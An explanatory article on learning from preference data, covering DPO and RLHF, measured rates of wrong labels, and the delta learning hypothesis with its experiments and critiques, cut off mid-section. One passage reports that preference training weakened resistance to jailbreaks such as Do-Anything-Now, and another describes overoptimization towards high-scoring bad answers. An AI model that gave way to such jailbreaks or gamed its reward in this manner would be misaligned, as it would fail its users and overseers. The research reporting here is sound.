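# Learning from preferences when most feedback is low quality and expert feedback is scarce

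## What does it mean for most feedback to be low quality?

Learning from preferences trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A judge, either a person or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training favors answers like it. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which leaves it able to produce both good and bad answers, and then use feedback to make the good ones more probable. Careful feedback is expensive. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on how laboratories collect such data, Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says buyers throw out much of the first batches. So most feedback is quick, cheap or both, and only a little comes from people who know the subject well.

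Feedback takes three forms. A demonstration is an answer that someone wrote for the model to copy. A comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and it produces a preference pair, made up of the chosen answer and the rejected one. A score is a number for a single answer, such as a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, or a pass from a program that tests the model's code. Each comparison carries little information, because it doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is (the quality gap) or whether either answer is any good. Developers still use comparisons heavily because, as Lambert points out, people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

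The best-known method uses all three. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which went into a dataset of roughly 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine model answers, and each ranking breaks down into 6 to 36 comparisons. A separate model learned from those comparisons to score any answer, and OpenAI then trained the language model on the scores.

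### The basic methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate demonstrations. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−log π(y)

averaged over all the answers in the data. Nothing in this formula depends on how good y is. If half the answers contain a mistake, a well-trained imitator makes that mistake about half the time. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the case of a misconception that 50% of people believe: a model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in 50% of its replies.

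Comparisons need a rule that connects verdicts to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that

chance that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction. A judge who follows this model will sometimes pick the worse answer, most often when the two are close.

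A reward model is a network that learns r from preference pairs. Its loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to maximise

average r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

over answers that the model itself produces. Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as SFT left it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has learned from. Without it, training can drift towards strange answers that get high scores and are in fact bad, a failure known as overoptimization.

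Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from a known result: the model that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

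−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The ratio π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) is how many times more probable the chosen answer has become since preference training began. Its logarithm is positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen. Multiplying this logarithm by β gives the answer's implicit reward. The second half of the formula computes the rejected answer's implicit reward, and subtracting it from the first gives the margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ converts the margin into the probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and −log turns a low probability into a large loss.

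At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the implied chance that the chosen answer wins is 50% for every pair. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, a fourfold shift in their relative probability. With β = 0.5, the implied chance rises to two thirds. With β = 0.1, reaching two thirds would take a 1,024-fold shift. A small β therefore lets the data pull the model much further from the reference model, which helps when the labels are right but is dangerous when they are wrong.

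Two features of DPO matter when the data is flawed. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, with most weight on pairs the model currently orders the wrong way. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that this weighting can amplify the error when the label is wrong. The loss also depends only on the margin between the two answers, and Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that in practice both can become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

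### Four kinds of low quality

“Low quality” can describe the answers or the judgments of them. The task of summarising an email that sets a deadline is enough to show the differences.

A dataset can have correct preference labels even when none of its answers is worth copying. Suppose two summaries both leave out a deadline, and one also invents a name. A judge correctly prefers the one without the invented name. SFT on the preferred summaries would teach the model to omit deadlines, but training on the comparison could still teach it not to invent names.

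Labels can also flip at random. For example, a tired judge might click the wrong button on one pair in ten, whatever the summaries contain. In the simplest model, every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, so ε is the flip rate of the whole dataset. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes a version in which close calls go wrong more often. The chance of a flip is 1 − σ(α × gap), where the gap is the true difference in reward and α measures how sensitive the judge is to it. With α = 1, a gap of 2 points gives 12% wrong labels and a gap of 0.2 gives 45%. This case is the Bradley-Terry model, so the standard methods already allow for some flipping of this sort. Random flips partly cancel as labels accumulate, and later work uses this property to correct for them.

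Errors with a consistent direction do not cancel out. Suppose a judge always picks the longer summary and misses that the extra sentence is false. Ten thousand more labels from this judge would only strengthen the model's preference for length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data. AI judges can share such habits. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judged the padded version better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's state during the work systematically shifts their labels, in which case the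 direction of error could change even within one person.

Sabotage is deliberately false feedback. For example, an annotator might label honestly except when the summaries mention a certain company, and then always pick the more flattering one. If such summaries make up 1% of the data, the overall flip rate hardly changes, yet nearly everything the model learns about that company could be false. A saboteur can also recognise the test questions that developers use to check annotators, and answer those correctly. An average error rate gives almost no information about this kind of feedback, and neither Liang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues include it in the noise models they study.

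### Two mixtures

A dataset can be mostly low quality in its answers or in its labels, and the difference decides which methods work.

In a mixed pool of answers, experts wrote a few and weaker writers or models wrote the rest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which describes training OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, used data with roughly this mix. Of the roughly 65,000 comparisons used for the final reward model, about 28,000 compared a human-written summary with a model's, and the rest compared two model summaries. Human-written summaries therefore filled a little over a fifth of the slots in these comparisons, though they were ordinary reference summaries, not the work of experts.

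In a mixed pool of labels, experts judge a few of the pairs and cheaper judges label the rest. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method of this sort that prioritises hard-to-judge pairs for human labelling, which reduces how many pairs people have to label.

A method may handle weak answers well but fail when labels are wrong, or the reverse. Suppose experts wrote only 100 of the 2,000 answers in 1,000 pairs, but every label is correct. SFT on all the answers mostly teaches the model to copy weak writing, while preference training gets 1,000 correct labels. Now suppose all the answers are excellent, but only 100 labels come from experts and the other 900 are wrong 30% of the time. SFT is unaffected because it ignores labels, but preference training gets 270 wrong ones.

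Even then, 73% of the labels are correct although 90% are low quality, so most labels can be low quality without most being wrong. When there are only two options, a judge who is wrong half the time provides no information, and one who is wrong more often picks the worse option more often than the better one. Learning from mostly low-quality labels therefore depends on the judges who provide them being right more often than not, at least on the kind of pair in question.

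### How many labels are wrong?

Most published figures measure how often two people agree, which is easier to determine than how often they are right. The projects above reported such figures, as did *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), which introduced Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF dataset of conversations.

| Data | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
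|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| Same, summaries from one baseline model | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Same, summaries from one baseline model | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who produced none of it | 77.3% |
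| HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues | Human judges, ties left out | 81% (chance: 50%) |
| MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues | Human judges, ties counted | 63% (chance: 33%) |

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20–40% of labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues give this range for both human and AI annotators and cite seven earlier works for it. The figure seems to come from one of the seven, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Its summary of known noise rates has only one row for human judges, a range of 19–37% attributed to crowd workers in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

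That study measured how often people agreed, not how often they were wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students and not crowd workers, to judge answers to the MT-Bench questions. Two judges agreed 81% of the time with ties left out and 63% with ties counted. The human part of the famous range, 19–37%, is therefore a rate of disagreement, and its upper end includes cases where one person saw a tie and the other saw a winner. The 15–34% that Gao and colleagues list for an AI judge on the same questions likewise matches how often GPT-4 disagreed with people, since it agreed with them 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them.

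If two judges each err independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). On this assumption, a disagreement rate of 19% means that each errs about 11% of the time, and the 28% among the Reddit labelers means about 17%. A result from Stiennon and colleagues roughly supports the second estimate. When they took the majority verdict of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, and independent errors of 17% per person, researchers included, would predict 78%. This fit is limited evidence because comparisons vary greatly in difficulty. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% after discussing a comparison. The formula also fails if judges share a bias, since two people who always choose the longer answer agree every time, even when that answer is worse.

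Some disagreement comes from the instructions. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, found that its researchers and annotators understood “harmless” differently, and attributed this to overly simple criteria. After the team changed its approach, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months.

Direct checks of label error are rarer and smaller. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), four annotators re-judged pairs from HH-RLHF without seeing the original labels. In one random sample of 100, they found 13 wrong labels and 18 pairs too close to call. In another, from a differently prepared part of the data, they found 33 wrong labels and 8 ties. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so even one dataset may not have a single error rate. *RLTHF* used a reward model instead of human checkers. After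 training on all the original labels, the model disagreed with 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in the Reddit data. This is weaker evidence, because a model trained on those labels would tend to repeat any bias the annotators shared. Still, DPO worked better after the disputed labels were reversed, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled.

Much of what these studies count as noise may be real disagreement rather than error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found real splits on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples of splits they read, more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and annotators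 differed over which they preferred. Mistakes in the answers played a part in only 14% of the sampled splits in one dataset and 24% in the other. Reward models trained in the standard way still learned similar margins for split pairs and for pairs on which everyone agreed.

People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same annotator gave to similar prompts. The typical annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more for over half of the pairs of similar prompts in the PRISM dataset, and for about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Some of those differences were probably justified, since the prompts were not identical.

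*Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports that three annotators checked 50 chosen answers from a filtered part of HH-RLHF and found more than 40% of them factually wrong. This is an error rate for the answers, not the preference labels, which may still have been correct because the rejected answers could have been worse. A model trained on the chosen answers with SFT would copy their mistakes. What a model would learn from the comparison depends on how the rejected answer differed.

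## Why can a comparison of two poor answers improve a model?

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve a good deal by training on preference data in which every answer is worse than what it can already write, if most of the labels are right. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. (The 8B means eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Within one family, models with more parameters are usually more capable.) It solved 76.0% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Two smaller models, Llama 3B and Llama 1B, solved 75.7% and 44.4%. When the researchers used DPO to make the 8B model prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's, its score rose from 76.0% to 81.5%.

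In their talk *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that imitation instead lowered the score, to 70.3% after SFT on the 3B model's answers and to 46.4% after SFT on the 1B model's answers.

"Delta" is Geng and colleagues' name for the quality gap. Their hypothesis takes a model M and a measure of quality μ, which could be human preference or anything else a developer wants more of. It states that natural preference pairs exist, with μ(chosen) > μ(rejected), that meet two conditions:

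1. The chosen answer is no better than what M can already do, so SFT on it harms M or at best does not help.
2. Preference training on the pair makes M better than the chosen answer.

The claim is only that some pairs of poor answers can improve a model. Geng and colleagues also found pairs with a real gap in quality that made a model worse, so in practice one needs to know which gaps help.

### A level to copy and a direction to follow

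SFT trains a model to copy a writer's mistakes as well as their correct answers, so the model's accuracy moves towards the writer's. If the writer solves 60% of a set of problems, a model that solves 90% will drift down towards 60%, and one that solves fewer than 60% will improve towards it.

The DPO loss depends on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. This margin grows whenever the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so the loss can keep falling after the model has surpassed the chosen answer's quality. The model learns from the differences between the two answers. In one pair from Geng and colleagues' data, a girl brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 27 pupils, three of them absent, with a teacher and an aide. The chosen answer, from a 3B model, counts 26 people and finds 4 cupcakes left over. The rejected answer, from a 1.5B model, leaves out the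 two adults and gets 6. An 8B model may well solve this problem already, and would then gain nothing by copying the chosen answer. But the contrast favours counting everyone the question mentions, which could also help with harder problems. In other pairs, the larger model gave more detail, or showed its working where the smaller one gave only a result.

### Experiments with a known gap

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea using the number of bold section headings in an answer as the measure of quality, because a program can count them. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them on average. The researchers collected 16,384 training examples with exact numbers of headings and trained copies of the model on them in several ways.

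| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the number of headings the model wrote. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number to 81.1, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. Reversing the preference lowered the number, and pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed it. The increase therefore came from the difference in headings and which answer was preferred, and DPO would not have produced it without them.

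The same result also shows a risk of training on comparisons, because the trained model put nearly every word in bold. A comparison indicates which answer has more of a good quality but not how much is enough, so training can increase that quality well past the useful amount. Developers have to stop the training early enough or use a larger β to limit how far the model changes.

Geng and colleagues trained two models on comparisons between answers from weaker models. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models, and removed every answer by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091, while the two models they trained, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were rated 1103 and 1176. On an average of eight benchmarks, direct preference optimization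 (DPO) raised the 3B model's score from 57.8 to 59.0 and the 8B model's from 63.9 to 64.5. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers lowered the scores to 54.0 and 56.1. The answers were weak, but the labels came from GPT-4, a far better judge than either Llama model would have been.

Another experiment used no strong judge. The 8B model and its 3B sibling each answered 50,000 prompts, and DPO then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the sibling's. The 8B model had written every chosen answer, so none was better than what it could already write. Its average still rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2, which is more convincing than the small 0.4-point gain because only the labels had changed.

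### Replacing a strong judge and strong writers

Tülu 3's developers made their preference data in the usual, expensive way. A pool of strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answered about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected answer. They used no judge and treated the larger model's answer as the better one. With a 3B model writing the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

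The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks of ability and six of safety.

| Preference data | Ability of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Ability after training | Safety after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 85.5 |
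| Original Tülu 3 data | various strong models | 63.0 | 87.3 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. Its 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that it is better, because both teams tried several random seeds and kept the best run.

Qwen 2.5 3B is hard to call weak, because its average score was about the same as that of the 8B model it helped to train, and it scored 63.1 against 31.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of the improvement in maths may have come from answers that were better than the 8B model's own. The 1.5B model is a cleaner test because its average was 11.4 points below the 8B model's. Training on a preference for its answers over a 0.5B model's still raised the 8B model's average by 2.1 points. The 8B model's GSM8K score rose from 76.0% to 79.8%, although the 1.5B model solved only 66.2% of those problems.

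The labels were also inexpensive, because the size rule simply prefers the larger model's answer. That answer is sometimes the worse one, and GPT-4o's labels differed from the rule's on 19.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. But relabelling all the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the size rule. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its original preference data. It worked with SimPO too, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model, though the gain was a point smaller.

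### When the gap points the wrong way

Every dataset, including the original one, made the model less safe, which the ability scores don't reflect. The model refused openly harmful requests about as often as before, but it became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. After training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, average resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7, and resistance to one set of jailbreaks, Do-Anything-Now, fell from 87.7 to 62.3.

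Geng and colleagues suggest that Qwen 3B was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 for resistance against 71.1. If so, training towards the larger model's answers would have improved maths but weakened resistance to jailbreaks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B was more resistant than Llama 1B (80.5 against 74.4) and training on that pair still reduced resistance to 82.0. Geng and colleagues attribute the general decline to the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets shared and which may not have brought out useful differences in safety. The scores are consistent with a shared cause, since the datasets that improved ability most also reduced safety most, but with only four datasets this pattern could be chance.

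For anyone building preference data from pairs of models, average scores are a poor guide to the gap between two models, because they differ in many ways at once. The model with the lower average may give better examples in the area that matters most.

### How large a gap, and how good an answer?

Geng and colleagues next built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, which gave the average gap in rating between the two models in each dataset. Tülu-3-8B-SFT improved more as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, and then the results levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data lay on the flat part of the same curve. This helps to explain how 3B answers rated 3.98 could do as well as answers rated 4.44, because the gap in both datasets was already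 past the point where widening it helped.

The quality of the chosen answers still mattered when it was low. The one dataset with chosen answers from the 1.5B model helped less than expected from the gap in quality between its chosen and rejected answers. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as the model in training, using a better writer added little. SFT, which trains a model to imitate answers, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, training the model to prefer 3B answers to weaker ones improved it more than training it to imitate 72B answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was somewhat unfair to SFT, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already imitated many excellent answers and had less to gain from more. Other research has found that the chosen answer's quality matters more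 than the gap, so this result may not hold for every kind of data.

### When both answers become less probable

Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model, while the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During this training, the model became less likely to produce both the chosen and the rejected answers.

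DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair because its loss depends only on the margin between them. Halving the chosen answer's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth of its value raises the ratio between them fourfold, so it lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's. But when both probabilities fall, the lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair, which no judge has compared.

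Whether making both answers less likely harms the model depends on how good those answers are. Geng and colleagues conjecture that the large models' answers were all much better than an 8B model's usual answers, so making both less likely taught the model to avoid good behaviour. By the same reasoning, the effect could be harmless or even useful when both answers are poor, since the model may then produce better answers of its own. That would help to explain how a model can surpass everything in its preference data. However, the experiments did not trace which answers became more likely instead, and Geng and colleagues leave open what, besides its size, makes a quality gap between two answers useful for training.

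### A proof in a simpler setting

Geng and colleagues also proved that comparisons can improve a student who is already better than both teachers. The proof is about logistic regression, a simple method that sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary. In their version, an arrow stands for each classifier, and another arrow θ* stands for the true rule. The closer a classifier's arrow points to θ*, the more points it sorts correctly. If α is the cosine of the angle between them, then

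accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π

A cosine of 0 means guessing, with 50% accuracy, and a cosine of 1 means no errors.

Take a student with a cosine of 0.8, a stronger teacher with 0.5 and a weaker teacher with 0.3. Their accuracies are 79.5%, 66.7% and 59.7%. Both teachers label random points, and training makes the student favour the stronger teacher's label over the weaker one's. Where the teachers agree, the push towards one label cancels the push away from the other, and the student learns nothing. Where they disagree, the student's arrow moves towards the stronger teacher's verdict. Over many points, these moves add up to the direction

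stronger teacher's arrow − weaker teacher's arrow

with both arrows scaled to length one. Along the true rule, this difference measures 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. It is positive, so it points the right way, even though either teacher alone would be a bad model to copy.

The difference also has a sideways part, made up of the teachers' errors. Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. A short period of training improves the student if

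(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap > 0

The overlap measures how much the student's error points in the same direction as the difference between the teachers' errors. In the example, the useful signal is 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.072. Dividing this by 0.8 gives 0.09, so training fails if the overlap is greater than 0.09. An error that both teachers make to the same degree cancels out. The harm comes from errors that the student already makes and that the stronger teacher makes more than the weaker one, because training reinforces them.

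In a space with many dimensions, such an overlap is unlikely to happen by chance, because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the teachers' errors in the example point in random directions, the overlap exceeds 0.09 about 12% of the time in 101 dimensions and about 0.01% of the time in 1,001. Geng and colleagues give a more cautious general guarantee. With a student at 80% accuracy and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

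The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If all three errors in the example are at right angles to one another, the student peaks at 79.6%, a tenth of a point above where it began, and more training in the same direction then makes it worse. If the two teachers' errors point the same way, at right angles to the student's, they mostly cancel and the student can reach about 88%. The ideal pair of teachers would therefore differ in little besides ability.

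A language model is far more complicated than the model in the proof. The proof's loss is also simpler than DPO's, since it has no reference model and gives every disagreement equal weight. In the theorem, the guaranteed gain keeps growing with the gap, whereas the language models' gains levelled off. The proof is best taken as showing that learning from two weaker teachers involves no contradiction.

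### From an experiment to large models

The Allen Institute for AI applied the idea in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Some of these are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on working by Qwen3 32B made the developers' model worse. They then used the same working as the chosen answers and much poorer working by Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, for 200,000 prompts. DPO on these pairs raised the 32B model from 66.2% to 70.7% on the AIME 2025 maths competition and from 75.8% to 81.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 83.9% to 80.6%. The 7B model's scores moved in the same directions on all three tests. Later reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score above its level before DPO, and the developers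 found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

Olmo 3 is good evidence that a model can still learn from comparisons when imitation has stopped working, but it does not show that two poor answers are enough. The preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B, which was stronger than the 32B Olmo model at that stage on most of the tests, with 90.2% on LiveCodeBench against 75.8%, so only the rejected answers were weak.

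By Geng and Lambert's account, the project was messier than the original experiments. The team combined two kinds of pairs. For one, they included weak models' answers in the pool that a judge ranked, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. For the other, they labelled pairs by model size. *Olmo 3* reports that, for the versions of the model that answer without long working, each kind of pair added something the other lacked. The team also found problems that the benchmarks had missed. Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Others did better on tests of hallucination (inventing false facts) but seemed to hallucinate more in ordinary use, which Geng and Lambert attribute to a bias towards length. They also found that an SFT model with a lower score could finish far ahead of a higher-scoring one after DPO, so a team that picks its best SFT model before preference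 training may pick the wrong one.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another team's attempt to use the Olmo 3 pairs, which at first gave worse results than SFT alone. The team's model was a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only a few of the network's many parts. Extra training rules keep all the parts in use. The team suspected that these rules, which they had tuned for earlier stages with much larger training steps, were interfering with DPO. After they switched the rules off, preference training improved the answers and preserved the model's reasoning. The same recipe had worked without this problem in an ordinary model, so the training setup was probably at fault, not the pairs.

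### Do weak pairs teach reasoning?

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a reasoning model, Nemotron-8B, and 16,500 maths problems. It compared two sources of preference pairs. In the first, the preferred answer came from s1-7B, a weak reasoning model, and the rejected answer came from the still weaker s1-3B. No one checked whether either answer was right. In the second, both answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and the correct answer was preferred to the incorrect one. DPO improved the model by a similar amount with either source. SFT on the s1-7B answers made the model worse, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's correct answers made it better. Geng and colleagues had found the same pattern in general chat.

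When Lee and colleagues replaced s1-7B with increasingly strong models to write the preferred answers, and kept s1-3B for the rejected ones, maths scores hardly changed. Scores in science and programming kept rising, although all the training problems were mathematical. A wider gap may therefore stop helping at different points in different subjects, and testing only the subject of the training data could miss part of the benefit. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality, as rated by a judge model, worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

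Lee and colleagues found that a model improved at maths even when it was trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones, which fits the hypothesis poorly. They took answers from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and formed pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong. The model in training began at about 71.1%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised its score to 73.0%, the best of the four results, and preferring one wrong answer to another raised it to 71.9%, the worst. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning and not from the final answer. That is possible, but nothing in the design made the reasoning better in the wrong answers than in the right ones. Part of the improvement may come from DPO on this kind of text, whichever answer it favours. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, reversed pairs did lower the scores, so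 the two studies differ, though by margins of only about a point.

On science questions, Lee and colleagues got slightly better results when the rejected answer was wrong (57.3% and 57.1%) than when it was right (56.7% and 56.6%). They link this to earlier findings that DPO often pushes the model away from rejected answers more than it pulls it towards chosen ones. If DPO works this way here, clearly bad answers could be nearly as useful as good ones.

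### When style gives the label away

The most direct challenge to the recipe concerns its use of only two writers. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that if one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, then any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. If the models write independently, a rule that looks only at bullet points can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

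½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

With shares of 80% and 20%, that comes to 80%. The model can then lower its DPO loss by learning to use bullet points instead of learning what makes the answers better. More data does not help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

Curci and colleagues started with a dataset of judged answers from many models, made for the 1B version of OLMo 2. They took its prompts and had pairs of models write new answers. The table shows how much each of the four trained models gained on average over seven benchmarks.

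| Trained model | Many writers, with a judge | One pair of writers (average of five pairs) | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

For every model, training on data from a single pair of writers worked much worse than training on the judged data. In a separate test on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the original dataset was made, the judged data raised the score by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

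The style bias was easy to detect. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier used only eleven formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, to rank a random chosen answer against a random rejected one. It ranked them correctly 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. When trained on single pairs, the models also became much better at telling chosen from rejected answers than when trained on the judged data, but they improved less on the benchmarks. This is consistent with the models learning style rather than substance, but it isn't proof, because Curci and colleagues did not retrain them with the style differences removed.

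Their experiments also do not test weak data directly. In one of the five pairs, Gemma2-27B wrote the chosen answers and Gemma2-9B wrote the rejected ones. These models solved 81% and 80% of GSM8K, while the four models in the table solved between 45% and 55%. Both writers were thus much stronger than the models being trained, as was the case when Geng and colleagues' 72B pairs did harm. Answer length may also matter. The chosen answer was the longer one about 82% of the time in the two Qwen3 pairs, but chosen answers were slightly shorter on average in Geng and colleagues' best dataset. Length cannot explain everything, though, because the OLMo 2 pairs had no bias towards longer answers and still did worse than the judged data.

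Geng and colleagues' relabelling experiment is also relevant to the dispute. When GPT-4o reversed a fifth of their labels, the writer of an answer became a much weaker predictor of its label. If the model had been relying on a harmful stylistic shortcut, its scores should have improved, but they did not. Style probably did little harm in that dataset, which suggests that the problem depends on how the two writers differ. A developer could check for the problem before training with a classifier like Curci and colleagues'.

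They tested using more writers as a remedy. With nine models of differing ability, paired at random across three tiers, no single habit distinguishes the chosen answers throughout the data. This is closer to the theorem's ideal case, in which the only consistent difference between the teachers is how good they are. Three of the four models trained on this data gained more than they had from single pairs of writers, but all four still did better with the judged data.

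## What do a few expert answers add to a pool of poor ones?

Most pools of answers are poor overall but contain a few good ones. These can matter far more than their number suggests if the labels identify them. Work on delta learning showed that a model can improve by training on pairs in which both answers are weak, but how much it improves, and at what, also depends on the quality of the best answers in the data.

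### When the good answer is missing

Coverage means whether good answers appear in the training data at all. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proved that DPO doesn't directly change the probability of an answer that appears in none of the pairs. The proof treats each answer's probability as a separate adjustable number. An answer outside the data doesn't enter the loss, so changing its probability doesn't change the loss.

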